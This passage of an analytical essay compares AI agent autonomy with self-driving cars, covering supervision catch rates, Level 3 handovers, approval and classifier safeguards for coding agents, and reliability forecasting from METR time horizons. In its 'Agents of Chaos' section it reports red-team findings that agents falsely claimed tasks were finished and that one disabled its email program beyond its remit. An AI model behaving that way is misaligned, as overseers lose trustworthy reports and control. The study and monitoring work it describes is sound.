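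Their version is more useful to a forecaster, since reaching the top level would at least indicate an ability, but it still doesn't give a failure rate. An accountant at the 99th percentile makes fewer mistakes than most accountants, but the number depends on the work and may be too high for a system whose output nobody will check.

Zheng and colleagues think scales built by analogy with driving often combine capability and permission in a single progression. In their procedure, reviewers first assess what a system can do, which sets the highest permission it can have. For example, a C4 system can have at most A4. The reviewers then consider the possible damage, whether people can reverse it and who is accountable, and choose a permission level at which the risk is acceptable. If the risk is too high even at A1, the developers have to redesign the system.

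They describe two deployed systems. One finds and repairs gaps in data from drilling sensors, and can plan a whole repair from a single request, which makes it C4. The company runs it at A3 because an unsupervised repair job could corrupt other data. The other helps engineers who review about 20,000 oil-field reports a year. It is C3, but it only gives advice, at A2, because wrongly sized equipment can't easily be replaced once it is installed down a well.

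Here a forecaster who looked only at permission would underestimate the technology, just as one who looked at Comet's level might overestimate it, so two scales are better than one. But the capability scale grades the kinds of things an agent can do, such as planning and coordinating tools, and not how often it does them correctly. An agent could become a hundred times more reliable and remain at C4. The drilling-data system accounts for reliability in its design instead, limiting each component to three or four steps of reasoning because language models are less dependable over longer chains.

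### How assisted evaluation works

Feng and colleagues recognize that someone has to check a developer's claim about an agent's level. They propose that an outside body issue "autonomy certificates" after the developer has shown that the agent behaves at a particular level and no higher. A level 3 certificate would be informative because it would mean that the agent consults its user before going ahead, but a level 5 certificate would rule nothing out because there is no higher level.

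A proposed three-step "assisted evaluation" would find an agent's level by measuring the least user involvement the agent needs to succeed. The user may be a person or another AI system standing in for one.

1. Choose a set of tasks and a success threshold, T. Run the agent with no help. If it achieves at least T, it is level 5.
2. If it falls short, run it again with a user who does what a level 4 user would do, such as approving or rejecting its actions. If it still falls short, add the help of a level 3 user, and so on down the scale until it reaches T. The user keeps a record of the help given.
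3. Assign the level that matches the help the agent was getting when it passed.

An agent that turns out to be level 1 would need five rounds of testing, so testers can save money by starting at the level they expect and adjusting from there.

This test is more informative than the developer's description, but it measures something slightly different from the definition of autonomy. A very capable agent that always waits for permission would stall in the first round, because nobody is there to reply, and get a lower level. An agent that never waits but often gets the answer wrong would also get a lower level. The cautious agent needs only a change of settings to work alone, while the inaccurate one needs to get better at the task.

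The result also depends heavily on T, but the proposal gives no value for it. In an invented example, testers give an agent 10,000 insurance claims to process under each kind of supervision.

| Help available | Claims handled correctly | Failures in 10,000 | Level if the agent first passes here |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 85% | 1,500 | 5 |
| Approvals | 95% | 500 | 4 |
| Approvals and advice | 99.2% | 80 | 3 |
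| A user who shares the work | 99.95% | 5 | 2 |
| A user who directs the work | 99.99% | 1 | 1 |

The same agent, with the same settings and on the same claims, gets a different level depending on T. If T is 80%, the agent passes without help and is level 5, the highest level. At 90% it needs approvals and is level 4, and at 99% it also needs advice and is level 3. At 99.9% it passes only when a user shares the work, so it is level 2.

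How hard it is to reach level 5 depends on T. A threshold of 80% allows 2,000 failures in 10,000 claims, and one of 99.9% allows 10. To meet the stricter threshold, this agent would have to cut its unaided failures from 1,500 to 10, a factor of 150. If its developers halved the failures every year, that would take a little over seven years. With the 80% threshold, the agent would be at level 5 throughout, so the scale would show no progress during the years when most of the work happened.

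Common benchmarks are also too small to test high thresholds. OSWorld, a computer-use test that Feng and colleagues mention, has 369 tasks. A single failure lowers the score to 99.7%, so an agent tested once on each task would need a perfect score to meet a 99.9% threshold. The procedure as sketched also counts every failure equally, though paying a claim a day late is much less serious than paying a fraudster.

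The same question about T arises when people argue that agents deserve more freedom. Anthropic concluded from its data that models could handle more autonomy than they exercise in practice, and called the difference a "deployment overhang". It based this partly on a comparison with work by METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems. METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% success rate on tasks that take a person nearly five hours, while the longest stretches of work in Claude Code lasted only around 42 minutes. Anthropic acknowledged that the two figures aren't directly comparable, because METR's refers to how long a person would take, not how long the model runs. A 50% success rate may also make an agent very useful to a programmer who checks its work, but it doesn't show that the programmer could stop checking.

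T also has to stay fixed for the steps between levels to have a definite size. Suppose T is 99.9% in the insurance example, and failures halve every year under every kind of supervision. The agent would go from level 2 to level 3 after three years, to level 4 after about five and a half, and to level 5 after a little over seven. The last step would be the shortest because approvals only cut failures from 1,500 to 500, so the agent would need to become just three times more reliable to work without them. This step would take longer if the human caught more errors at level 4. If approvers caught 99 errors in every 100, like the driver in the earlier example, it would take more than six and a half years.

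## Supervision: who catches the errors

As the insurance example showed, the size of the last step depends on how good the supervisor is at catching errors, and a good record under supervision doesn't show how big that step is.

### What a supervised record measures

A supervised system's failure rate reflects both the human and the machine. The pair in the first driving example (top row below) failed once every 100,000 miles, but very different pairs could have the same rate.

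| Miles between the machine's errors | Share the driver catches | Miles between failures that get through | Improvement needed to keep that record without the driver |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1,000 | 99% | 100,000 | 100 times |
| 10,000 | 90% | 100,000 | 10 times |
| 50,000 | 50% | 100,000 | 2 times |
| 100,000 | 0% | 100,000 | None |

Someone who saw only the third column couldn't tell whether the company was years from removing the driver or could do it tomorrow.

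Counting interventions helps distinguish the two machines, since the driver in the first row steps in 99 times every 100,000 miles and the driver in the second row only nine times. But the count also depends on the driver's attention. If the driver in the first row gets bored and catches only 90% of the same machine's errors, interventions fall from 99 to 90 per 100,000 miles, which looks like a slight improvement in the machine, while failures rise from one to ten.

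The joint record can also hide progress. If the machine improves from the first row to the second while the driver's attention declines enough to offset the improvement, the record stays flat even though the machine has become ten times better. Premise 2 therefore means that nobody can work out the machine's own failure rate from supervised records without knowing how many errors the human catches, not that these records always make the machine look better than it is.

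### Why people are poor at watching good machines

That catch rate probably falls as the machine improves. Bainbridge (1983) explained why in *Ironies of Automation*, which is mainly about industrial plants where an operator watches an automatic control system and takes over when something goes wrong. Vigilance experiments had found that even highly motivated people can't effectively monitor a display for more than about half an hour when very little happens on it. Making operators keep a log doesn't solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

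Taking over is difficult too. Manual skills fade without practice, so an expert who has spent years monitoring may have become a beginner again. The operator also needs to know what the process has been doing. In manually run plants, operators might come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for it, but someone taking over in an emergency doesn't have that time. Emergencies also tend to need unusual actions, which take more skill than normal running. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need a human to step in, may need the greatest investment in operator training.

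A driver watching a road has more to look at than an operator watching a steady dial, so the half-hour limit may not apply to cars, but the need for quick action does. Bainbridge thought the response to failures that unfold within a few seconds had to be automatic. If engineers couldn't make that response reliable, and the consequences of failure were unacceptable, she thought they shouldn't build the process.

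Drivers often need more than a few seconds to take back control from a self-driving car. Stanford University researchers had people play a smartphone game in a self-driving car, then abruptly made them return to driving. Most needed more than five seconds to regain control, according to the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette's *Robot cars can't count on people* (2017). Waymo's *Why we're aiming for fully self-driving vehicles* (2015), published while the company was still a Google project, cites two more results. The Virginia Tech Transportation Institute found that drivers needed between five and eight seconds to regain control safely, and in an NHTSA study some participants took up to 17 seconds to respond to an alert and take over.

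At 65 miles per hour, a car covers roughly 480 feet in five seconds, 760 feet in eight and 1,600 feet in 17. The slowest drivers matter most. Ten seconds' warning would be enough for most people in these studies, but if even one driver in 100 needs longer, slow handovers alone would account for the full 1% of errors that a driver who catches 99% can miss.

### Google's highway tests

Google had planned to sell a car that drove itself on freeways and left the rest to its owner. In the autumn of 2012 it lent Lexus cars to employees from outside the project for their commutes. They drove to the freeway, merged, settled into a lane and switched the system on. Google told them the technology was at an early stage and they had to pay attention 100% of the time. They signed forms promising to do so and knew they were on camera.

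The volunteers liked the cars, and one reported having the energy to exercise and cook dinner after work. But they didn't watch the road as they had promised. One turned round at 65 miles per hour to search the back seat for a laptop to charge a phone with. Business Insider reported that another fell asleep at about 55 miles per hour. John Krafcik, then Waymo's chief executive, said Google ended the project after that. When Waymo showed journalists the footage in 2017, Krafcik called it "pretty scary" and explained that people find it hard to take over because they have lost "contextual awareness" (Lincoln Daily News, *Google ditched autopilot driving feature*).

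Google considered features to keep drivers engaged, then decided to build cars that would need no human intervention. It suspected that getting bored people to pay attention was "probably just as hard" as getting a car to drive itself.

The tests were weak as an experiment. Google gave no count of lapses, had no comparison group, and had another motive for its decision, since a car that needs a driver is no use to people who can't drive. Still, the drivers had unusually strong reasons to pay attention, because their employer was filming them. The tests are good evidence that a promise to pay attention can't be relied on, but they don't show how many errors an inattentive driver would have missed.

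### Level 3 on paper

Level 3 depends on the handover more than any other level. Sheridan, who co-wrote the 1978 scale, is one of Level 3's critics. In *A critique of the SAE conditional driving automation definition*, Inagaki and Sheridan (2018) asked what the car should do if the user doesn't respond.

They compared several designs. In the simplest, which they took to be the one implied by the 2016 version of J3016, the car asks the driver to take over within a set time and then switches itself off, whether or not anyone has responded. Let *p* be the probability that the driver takes over, *a* the benefit when that happens, and *c* the cost of a moving car that nobody is driving. The expected value of the design is

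*pa* − (1 − *p*)*c*.

In a second design, the car makes the same request but keeps driving until the person has actually taken over, and otherwise tries to bring itself to a safe state. If *b* is the benefit of that automatic fallback, the expected value is

*pa* + (1 − *p*)*b*.

The second design is better by (1 − *p*)(*b* + *c*), which is more than zero unless every driver always responds. Inagaki and Sheridan also considered a design with a button that lets drivers refuse the request. It was better than the simplest design but not as good as the second.

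They argued that the best design doesn't fit any level on the scale, because Level 3 makes the human the fallback and Level 4 doesn't let the car rely on the human to respond. They proposed either changing the definition of Level 3 or restoring a category from the 2014 version of the standard, in which the car requests help but can reach a safe state without it.

The algebra is sound, but designers can't simply choose to have an automatic fallback. A car that can always stop safely by itself has met the hardest requirement of Level 4, and its maker has little reason to ask the driver to take over. A car that can do this only sometimes is still at Level 3, and its safety depends on the driver responding in the remaining cases. Level 3 is therefore an awkward place to stop, because making it safe takes much of the work of Level 4 and the owner still can't sleep during the drive.

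### Level 3 on sale

The German carmakers that first sold Level 3 have since dropped it. Mercedes-Benz launched Drive Pilot in the US in late 2023, as the first system there that let drivers take their eyes off the road, and had shelved it by January 2026, according to Dnistran's *The Only 'Eyes-Off' Driving System For Personal Cars In America Is Dead*. BMW then dropped its Personal Pilot L3, according to electrive's *Following Mercedes, BMW also abandons Level 3 automated driving* (2026). Stellantis had already shelved its Level 3 programme in 2025.

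BMW's change gives a rough idea of what a supervisor is worth to a carmaker.

| | Level 3: Personal Pilot L3 | Level 2 replacement: Motorway Assistant |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Top speed | 60 km/h | 130 km/h |
| Driver may read emails | Yes | No |
| Price | €6,000 | €1,450 (in the iX3) |
| Where BMW could offer it | Germany | 60 countries |

BMW could offer more than twice the speed at about a quarter of the price when the driver was responsible for watching the road. The comparison isn't exact because the replacement is a newer design and the €6,000 package also included Level 2 features, according to BMW Group's *Skupina BMW postavlja nov mejnik na področju avtomatizirane vožnje*.

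BMW cited limited customer benefit and a lack of demand, not handovers, as heise's *Autonomous Driving* reported. S&P Global (2026) adds the cost of sensors and validation, slow regulation, and liability, which moves from the driver to the manufacturer at Level 3. The consultancy TechInsights, in *BMW's L3 Retreat* (2026), thought that BMW had "managed rather than solved" the handover problem. These explanations are compatible. A maker that pays for crashes will restrict the system to slow traffic on good motorways, where a late response does little harm, so customers have few chances to use it.

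Other companies are still pursuing Level 3. Volkswagen received a permit to test it in the Chinese city of Hefei and aims to deliver cars in 2027 (Lambert, 2026, *Volkswagen gets L3 autonomous driving test permit in China, eyes 2027*). General Motors plans an eyes-off system for the 2028 Cadillac Escalade IQ (Walford, 2026, *Autonomous Hands-Off Driving Coming to GM 1st to 2028 Cadillac Escalade IQ*). S&P Global expects cheaper sensors and better software to make the next Level 3 cars more viable than the first, though it forecasts much faster growth for advanced Level 2. Mercedes-Benz is opening early access to its Level 2 Assist Pro in some Californian cities in December 2026 (Walford, 2026, *Autonomous & Self-Driving Vehicle News*).

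### Remote staff

A car with no human on board may still have a person elsewhere involved in driving it. A remote assistant only advises the car, while a remote driver steers, brakes and accelerates.

Tesla appears to use remote driving at least some of the time. *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (Motorhead, 2026), an analyst's reading of the crash reports that companies must file with NHTSA, published in a newsletter critical of Tesla, counted five crashes in which a remote operator was driving a Tesla robotaxi. Three happened after 22 January 2026, when Tesla began removing the safety monitors who rode in its cars. In four of the five, the car had stopped or couldn't continue before the operator took control. By the same count, none of more than 2,700 reports that Waymo and its competitor Zoox had filed since 2021 described a person driving remotely at the time of a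 crash.

That difference is suggestive, but the reports can't show how often remote staff help, because they cover only trips that ended in a crash and leave out those where an operator steered a stuck car to safety. Remote advice is even harder to detect, because a Waymo car that followed bad advice into a kerb would still have been driving itself. The companies also write the descriptions themselves. In two of its five reports, according to Motorhead, Tesla mentioned the remote operator only in the written account and not in the box for the type of driver.

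Remote driving doesn't by itself rule out Level 4, as Motorhead acknowledges. The level depends on when the human becomes involved. If the car has already stopped safely and a person then drives it round an obstacle, the person has helped it continue the trip but hasn't caught a dangerous error. If the car can't stop safely without the person, it is a Level 3 car with a remote driver. If someone watches the video all the time, ready to press a stop button, the car is still supervised, even with nobody in it.

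A driverless fleet therefore has two failure rates, one for getting stuck and one for doing harm. Remote staff can help stuck cars so that passengers barely notice, and a company that can pay enough staff can tolerate a fairly high rate of getting stuck. The rate of harm has to be very low without their help, because a person who joins after the car has stopped is too late to prevent a crash.

### How people supervise coding agents

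People also watch AI agents less closely as they get used to them, but they don't stop watching. As users of Claude Code gain experience, they let it run without approvals more often, but they also interrupt it more. According to Anthropic, people with around 10 sessions interrupted in 5% of turns, and more experienced users in around 9%. (A turn is a stretch of work that lasts until the agent finishes, asks something or is interrupted.) Anthropic interprets this as a shift from checking each action beforehand to watching the work and stepping in.

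That is plausible, but interruptions show only the problems that users noticed, and many interruptions were unrelated to errors. In 32%, users supplied missing technical context or corrections. In 17%, the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in 7%, the user had enough help to carry on alone.

Among Anthropic's own staff, interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session between August and December 2025. As with the bored driver, that could have meant less attention, but the success rate on the hardest tasks doubled over the same period, so at least part of the drop probably came from real improvement. When customers' agents acted through Anthropic's programming interface, 87% of actions on the simplest tasks had some human involvement, compared with 67% on the most complex. Anthropic points out that approving each step becomes less practical as the number of steps grows.

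Agents can also ask for help. Anthropic found that on the most complex tasks, Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often as people interrupted it. But *SWE-chat* (2026), a study of real users' sessions with coding agents, found that across all tasks Claude Code asked for clarification in about 3% of turns, while users interrupted in 3.5% to 5.2%. Much more often, users let the agent finish and then corrected it, which happened after roughly 46% of prompts. Judging these agents by the code that people finally kept would therefore give them credit for a great deal of human correction.

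Approving actions one at a time works much less well. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission requests. Most of those requests are probably harmless, so the figure alone doesn't show that users miss dangerous ones. Anthropic therefore paid for a test in which 1,053 professional testers worked on a coding task and reviewed the agent's commands. Partway through, a clearly dangerous command replaced one of the requests. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more requests.

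This looks much like the vigilance problem that Bainbridge described. A driver who catches 99% of the machine's errors cuts the failure rate by a factor of 100, but an approver who catches 13.6% cuts it by a factor of only about 1.16. Removing such an approver would hardly change the failure rate, so for this kind of supervision the last step may be much smaller than it was for cars.

There are reasons to think real users do better. The testers weren't working on their own projects and had nothing to lose, and Anthropic was arguing for replacing approvals with an automatic check. People also look harder at some requests than at others, and users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents. But a catch rate several times higher would still be far below 99%.

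Since 14 August 2026, new sessions on Anthropic's individual and team plans have used the automatic check by default, unless the user had already chosen another setting. A separate classifier examines each action and blocks those that look destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's own environment. It stopped 89% of the dangerous commands in the same test, so about one-ninth as many would get through as with the agent alone. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user. Like a driver asked to take over a Level 3 car, the user may not have been following, but the agent can wait for as long as the user needs.

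Users don't always know whether they are supervising. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026) describes tests of five commercial agents in May and June 2026. When Claude was set to "Needs approval", an automatic reviewer sometimes approved actions, such as creating an email draft, without telling the user. The testers found no way to set permissions for the remote browser in ChatGPT's agent mode. Five of the 30 agents that Staufer and colleagues examined gave users no easy way to step in or steer after sending a request.

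A stated level of autonomy can therefore be too low. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) argues that if people approve everything as a formality, the agent's real level is higher than its settings suggest. It proposes measuring the supervisor as well as the agent: how long people take to approve, how often they edit or reject, and whether they spot wrong proposals that testers have planted and will block before any harm is done. For agents that hand work back to a person, it recommends timing how long that person takes to regain competent control, as the driving researchers did.

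### Agents that don't know when to hand back

A supervisor who isn't watching closely depends on the machine to call for help at the right moment. *Agents of Chaos* tested this by having twenty researchers spend two weeks trying to make AI agents fail. The agents, which ran on Claude Opus 4.6 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.5, had their own email accounts, lasting memory and almost unrestricted control of a virtual computer. They could send emails and run commands on their own, but they stayed at level 2 on Mirsky's scale because they didn't reliably hand control back to a person.

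The agents readily asked their owners for detailed instructions, even when told to act on their own, so they weren't simply overconfident. But at level 3, an agent has to notice that it is near its limits before it gets stuck. One agent that was asked to keep some information secret had no tool for deleting emails, so it disabled its whole email program without properly checking that the information was gone.

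In several cases, agents also reported that they had finished a task when the state of the computer showed that they hadn't. Bainbridge wanted automatic systems to "fail obviously", and these agents did the opposite. A driver who looks up can see that the car has drifted out of its lane, but an agent's false report gives its supervisor a reason not to check the computer, which is the only way to find the error.

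The study was designed to find failures, so it shows that they can happen but not how often. Anthropic has released stronger models since then.

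## Reliability: how rare failures must become and how that is shown

Once nobody is checking the machine's work, only its own failure rate matters. According to Premise 3, that rate has to fall a long way, and developers need a new kind of evidence that it has. A system may be safe enough years before anyone can show it.

### Counting nines

A system that works 99% of the time has two nines and one that works 99.9% of the time has three, but a count of nines means little without a unit. About one person dies on American roads for every 100 million miles driven. That is eight nines of reliability per mile, seven per ten-mile trip, and ten per decision if a driver makes 100 decisions a mile. The gap between two systems is the same in any unit, so a car with ten times the human death rate is always one nine short. The useful number for a forecaster is therefore how many nines are left to gain.

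The per-decision figure comes from *Humans are very reliable agents* (alyssavance, 2022), in which Alyssa Vance asked why AI was advancing so quickly on benchmarks while self-driving cars seemed stuck. She answered that benchmarks score average performance, while driving requires a machine to match people's worst-case performance. On MNIST, an easy test of reading handwritten digits, the best models got about 99.9% right. Accuracy much above that couldn't be usefully measured, because the test has only 10,000 images and a handful are ambiguous. Redwood Research, an AI safety group, had reached about 99.997% with a text generator. Vance estimated that human drivers were still around five nines better.

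Some commenters on the post thought this comparison unfair, and they had a point. Drivers make few life-or-death decisions, and they can correct most mistakes with the next decision. Wide lanes and crash barriers keep other mistakes from causing harm. Suppose drivers and roads together correct 9,999 of every 10,000 bad decisions. One bad decision in a million would then be enough for ten nines, and the text generator would be less than two nines short of that rate.

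Vance's point about averages holds despite the objection. Suppose one situation in 1,000 is unusual, and a car handles 99.99% of ordinary situations correctly but only half of the unusual ones. It handles about 99.94% of all situations correctly, but the unusual ones cause five-sixths of its failures. Cutting its failures in ordinary situations by 90% would reduce total failures by only 15%.

### The heavy tail

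Philip Koopman, a safety researcher at Carnegie Mellon, argues that unusual situations on the road may form a "heavy tail", meaning that there are so many kinds, each very rare, that together they happen fairly often. If so, the obvious method of driving a car until it fails, fixing the cause and carrying on would not work.

Two hypothetical cars each fail once every 10,000 miles. The first has ten faults, and each one causes a failure every 100,000 miles. The second has 100,000 faults, and each one causes a failure every billion miles. Both companies test for a million miles, see about 100 failures and fix every fault they find. The first company has almost certainly found all ten faults, so its car is now close to perfect. The second has found about 100 faults out of 100,000, so its failure rate has dropped by 0.1%. Before the test, a forecaster could not have told the two cars apart by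 their failure rates.

Real roads presumably lie somewhere between the two, and one fix can deal with many faults. One of Vance's commenters observed that a driver who sees something puzzling ahead slows down just in case. A car that reliably did the same would have a response to thousands of situations its engineers had never thought of. But it would first have to detect that a situation was puzzling, and the agents that couldn't detect when to hand control back lacked that ability.

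### The march of nines

Andrej Karpathy, who led Tesla's self-driving work from 2017 to 2022, called improving reliability "a march of nines" in Patel's *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*, a podcast interview from October 2025. A demonstration that works 90% of the time has reached only the first nine, and in his experience every further nine takes the same amount of work. He thought Tesla had gained two or three nines in his five years there, or one every 20 to 30 months. After a perfect drive around Palo Alto in a Waymo car in about 2014, he had mistakenly thought the technology was very close.

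Karpathy's rule describes steady progress, though it sounds gloomy. The made-up developer whose engineers cut failures tenfold every year progresses in the same way. Counting nines shows this steadiness, whereas the success rate misleadingly suggests a slowdown, because the second nine adds nine percentage points and the third adds only 0.9. If he is right, the defenders of continuity have a good argument.

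The later nines may take more work than the earlier ones. In a million miles of driving, engineers get 1,000 failures to study from a car that fails every 1,000 miles, but only ten from a car that fails every 100,000 miles. To collect the same number of failures, the fleet has to drive ten times as far for each added nine. If the tail is heavy, engineers also learn less from each failure. A growing fleet, good simulators and fixes that generalize could offset this, but equal work per nine would then depend on them. Karpathy offered the claim of equal work as a summary of his experience, and wasn't sure how many nines Tesla had gained.

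### What failure-free miles prove

Suppose a car has a probability *p* of failing in any given mile, independently of the other miles. The probability that it drives *N* miles without failing is

(1 − *p*)^*N* ≈ e^(−*pN*).

If a car's failure rate per mile is *p*, its chance of driving *N* miles without a failure is e^(−*pN*). Testers working at 95% confidence rule out every value of *p* that makes this chance less than 5%. The chance is exactly 5% when *pN* = ln 20, which is about 3. A record of *N* miles with no failures therefore shows, at 95% confidence, that the failure rate is below about 3/*N*.

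If Karpathy's perfect drive was 20 miles long, it ruled out only cars that fail more often than about once every seven miles.

*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report by Kalra and Paddock for the American research organization RAND, applied the same reasoning to deaths. Traffic crashes in the US killed 1.09 people per 100 million miles driven in 2013. To show that it was no worse than human drivers, a self-driving fleet would have to cover 275 million miles (3 divided by that rate) without a death. That would take 100 cars 12.5 years, driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour. One death along the way would raise the requirement to about 435 million miles.

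Measuring the death rate takes much longer than showing that it is below a limit. To estimate it to within 20%, the fleet would have to drive until 96 deaths had occurred, which at the human rate would take 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same 100 cars. Both calculations give far fewer miles for less serious events.

| Event | Human rate per 100 million miles | Miles without one to show a rate no worse | Miles to measure the rate to within 20% |
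| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Death | 1.09 | 275 million | 8.8 billion |
| Reported injury | 77 | 3.9 million | 125 million |
| Reported crash | 190 | 1.6 million | 51 million |

Kalra and Paddock concluded that companies couldn't prove their cars safe by test-driving them before release. Commercial fleets have since made it possible to accumulate miles much faster. Waymo's cars had carried passengers for more than 50 million miles with nobody driving by the end of 2024, according to the website Live in the Future. Even with no deaths, that distance would only have shown that the death rate was below about 6 per 100 million miles, a limit more than five times the human average. But a fleet that drives 5 million miles a week covers 275 million in about a year. These miles accumulate only after the driver has been removed, so the decision to remove the driver has to rest on less direct evidence.

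Some of the confidence in a car's safety comes from what people already knew about it before the driving. In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a message to a mailing list for safety engineers, a researcher whose group had reworked the RAND problem objected that nobody starts from complete ignorance. Companies take many precautions before a car reaches the road, so the realistic question is how much the driving adds to the confidence they already have. Even then, the researcher wrote, strong claims remain hard to prove, and people's final confidence depends heavily on their initial confidence.

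How much a record without deaths should reassure someone depends on what they believed beforehand. Suppose a car is either as safe as a human driver or ten times as dangerous, and it drives 27.5 million miles without a death. That record is about 15 times as likely if the car is safe as if it is dangerous. Someone who gave the car a 50% chance of being safe should now give it 94%, while someone who began at 90% should move to 99%, and a sceptic who began at 10% should move only to 62%. If the worry is that the car is only twice as dangerous as a human driver, the same shift in opinion takes nearly 250 million miles without a death. Changes to the software or the roads also complicate the estimate, because the earlier miles then describe a slightly different system.

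### Evidence that arrives sooner

Minor crashes are frequent enough to count. When Kalra and Paddock wrote, Google's fleet had driven 1.3 million miles since 2009 and had 11 crashes, two of them with injuries and none with deaths. That was too little data to compare injury rates with those of human drivers. By December 2024, Waymo and the insurer Swiss Re had 25.3 million miles to analyse. At the national rates in the table, human drivers covering that distance would have had about 48 reported crashes, 19 reported injuries and 0.3 deaths. According to Live in the Future, their study found 88% fewer property damage claims and 92% fewer injury claims than with human drivers.

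Differences that large are good evidence about ordinary crashes. They are evidence about deaths only if cars that have fewer minor crashes also have fewer fatal ones. That is likely for crashes with the usual causes, such as a driver looking away or following too closely. But a machine could avoid nearly all of those and still occasionally do something disastrous that no sober person would, and 25 million miles might not include an example. Minor crashes are the weakest evidence about such rare disasters, which may be where the remaining danger lies.

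Kalra and Paddock also recommended developing other methods, which according to the engineering site GlobalSpec included simulators, scenario tests, mathematical modelling and pilot studies. Simulation is especially useful for events that are rare but known. A developer can simulate a child running out from behind a parked van 10,000 times in an afternoon, at different speeds and in different light. Developers can also replay a test driver's intervention in simulation to see whether the car would have crashed without it. This helps to separate the machine's performance from the human's, which supervised records mix together, though only partly.

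But a simulator contains only the situations that people thought to include, or that software generated from those. If it covers 1,000 of the second invented car's 100,000 faults, the developers could fix every failure it produces and still leave 99% of the faults in place. So a billion simulated miles can't simply replace a billion real ones in the 3/*N* rule.

### Time horizons and half-lives

The usual measure for AI agents is the time horizon, which METR introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). It is the length of task that an agent completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%, where length is the time a skilled person takes. METR pays professionals to attempt most of the tasks and averages the times of those who succeed. It also runs each agent several times on each task and fits a curve of success rate against task length. The 50% horizon is the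 task length at which the curve crosses 50%. Agents typically finish several times faster than people, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*.

A 50% success rate is a long way from what an unsupervised agent needs. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a simple way to get from one to the other. Suppose an agent has the same chance of failing in each minute of human work, as it would if a task were a chain of small steps and any failed step ruined the whole. If *s* is its chance of getting through one minute, its chance of getting through *t* minutes is *s*^*t*. By definition, the chance is one half when *t* equals the 50% horizon *H*, so *s* = 2^(−1/*H*), and

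success on a task of length *t* = 2^(−*t*/*H*).

*H* then works like the half-life of a radioactive atom. If an agent has a 50% chance of finishing one day's work, it has a 25% chance of finishing two days' work. By the same formula, the longest task an agent can do at a success rate *q* is *H* × log₂(1/*q*).

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that the best public models now have a 50% horizon of up to 27 hours, and that horizons double about every 3.6 months. Putting those figures into Ord's model gives the following.

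| Success rate | Longest task at that rate now | Wait until an eight-hour task reaches that rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 80% | 8.7 hours | None |
| 90% | 4.1 hours | 3.5 months |
| 99% | 23.5 minutes | 16 months |
| 99.9% | 2.3 minutes | 28 months |
| 99.99% | 14 seconds | 40 months |

The lower rows are 12 months apart because, when failures are rare, the failure rate is almost exactly proportional to *t*/*H*. Cutting it tenfold on the same task therefore requires a horizon ten times as long, which takes 3.3 doublings, or about a year. Ord estimated about two years for each additional nine of reliability, using the seven-month doubling time that METR reported in early 2025.

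Under this model, the last step is long but predictable. An agent that succeeds half the time on more than a day's work can do only about two minutes' work at three nines (99.9% reliability), so the 50% figure makes it look much closer to working alone than it is. But anyone who knew the horizon and the doubling time could have predicted when the agent would reach each nine. This is the same march of nines Karpathy described, at roughly twice the pace he remembered from Tesla.

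### Whether the model fits

Ord's model, which assumes a constant failure rate, predicts that an agent's 80% horizon (the task length at which it succeeds 80% of the time) should be about a third of its 50% horizon. METR's 2025 paper found that 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than 50% horizons. Success therefore declines more gradually with task length than the model predicts, with agents failing more often on short tasks and less often on long ones.

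People show the same pattern more strongly. In METR's data, they succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half and more than 20% of the time on 12-hour tasks. If their failure rate were constant, they would finish only 0.4% of the 12-hour tasks, which are eight half-lives long. One explanation is that people notice their mistakes and fix them, so an early mistake doesn't have to ruin a long task. When METR read through agents' failed runs in 2025, it found that newer models were also markedly better at adapting to mistakes than GPT-4, which had tended to repeat the action that hadn't worked.

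By February 2026, a reanalysis of METR's data had persuaded Ord to give up the constant rate. Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, adopted a more flexible formula that adds an exponent *k*:

success = 2^(−(*t*/*H*)^*k*).

When *k* is 1, this is the old model, and when *k* is below 1, the failure rate falls as the task goes on. Estimates of *k* clustered around 0.6 for agents, compared with 0.37 for people.

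The change makes the outlook for high reliability worse, because with the 50% point fixed, fewer failures late in a task mean more failures early on. This holds even if late failures are rarer because agents repair their errors. With *H* at 27 hours and *k* at 0.6, the 99% horizon drops from 23.5 minutes to about 84 seconds, and each further nine takes 20 months instead of 12. The 99.9% horizon comes out at under two seconds, too short for almost any task, which is a sign that the formula is being applied beyond its valid range. Ord also noted that METR's own curve fits the data slightly better and gives a 99% horizon 20 times as long as the new formula's. He called horizons at that level "deeply uncertain".

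There is better evidence that each nine takes a fixed time than there is for how long that time is. The 50% and 80% horizons in METR's 2025 paper doubled at nearly the same pace, every 207 and 204 days, and *k* has changed little as models improved. If the curve keeps its shape as it shifts towards longer tasks, each nine will still take a fixed time. METR expects a similar trend at higher success rates but hasn't measured it.

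### Failures that cluster

A falling failure rate may also be misleading. METR reports that GPT-5, with a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes, succeeded every time on around a third of the tasks close to that length, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Its 50% success rate therefore did not mean that it had an even chance of succeeding on each task.

Mixing easy and hard tasks can produce the flatter curve even if the agent never repairs its errors. Suppose an agent has a constant failure rate on each kind of task, with a half-life of 100 hours on the easy half and one hour on the hard half. Its overall 50% horizon is about five hours. Given that horizon, Ord's first model would predict almost no success on 50-hour tasks, but the agent completes 35% of them, nearly all easy ones. The model would also predict a 99% horizon of more than four minutes, but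 the actual one is under two minutes. On the easy tasks alone, it is 87 minutes. If the developers can't tell the two kinds apart beforehand, they face Koopman's problem. If they can, they can restrict the agent to the easy kind and let it work unsupervised on much longer tasks, just as a robotaxi company chooses its streets.

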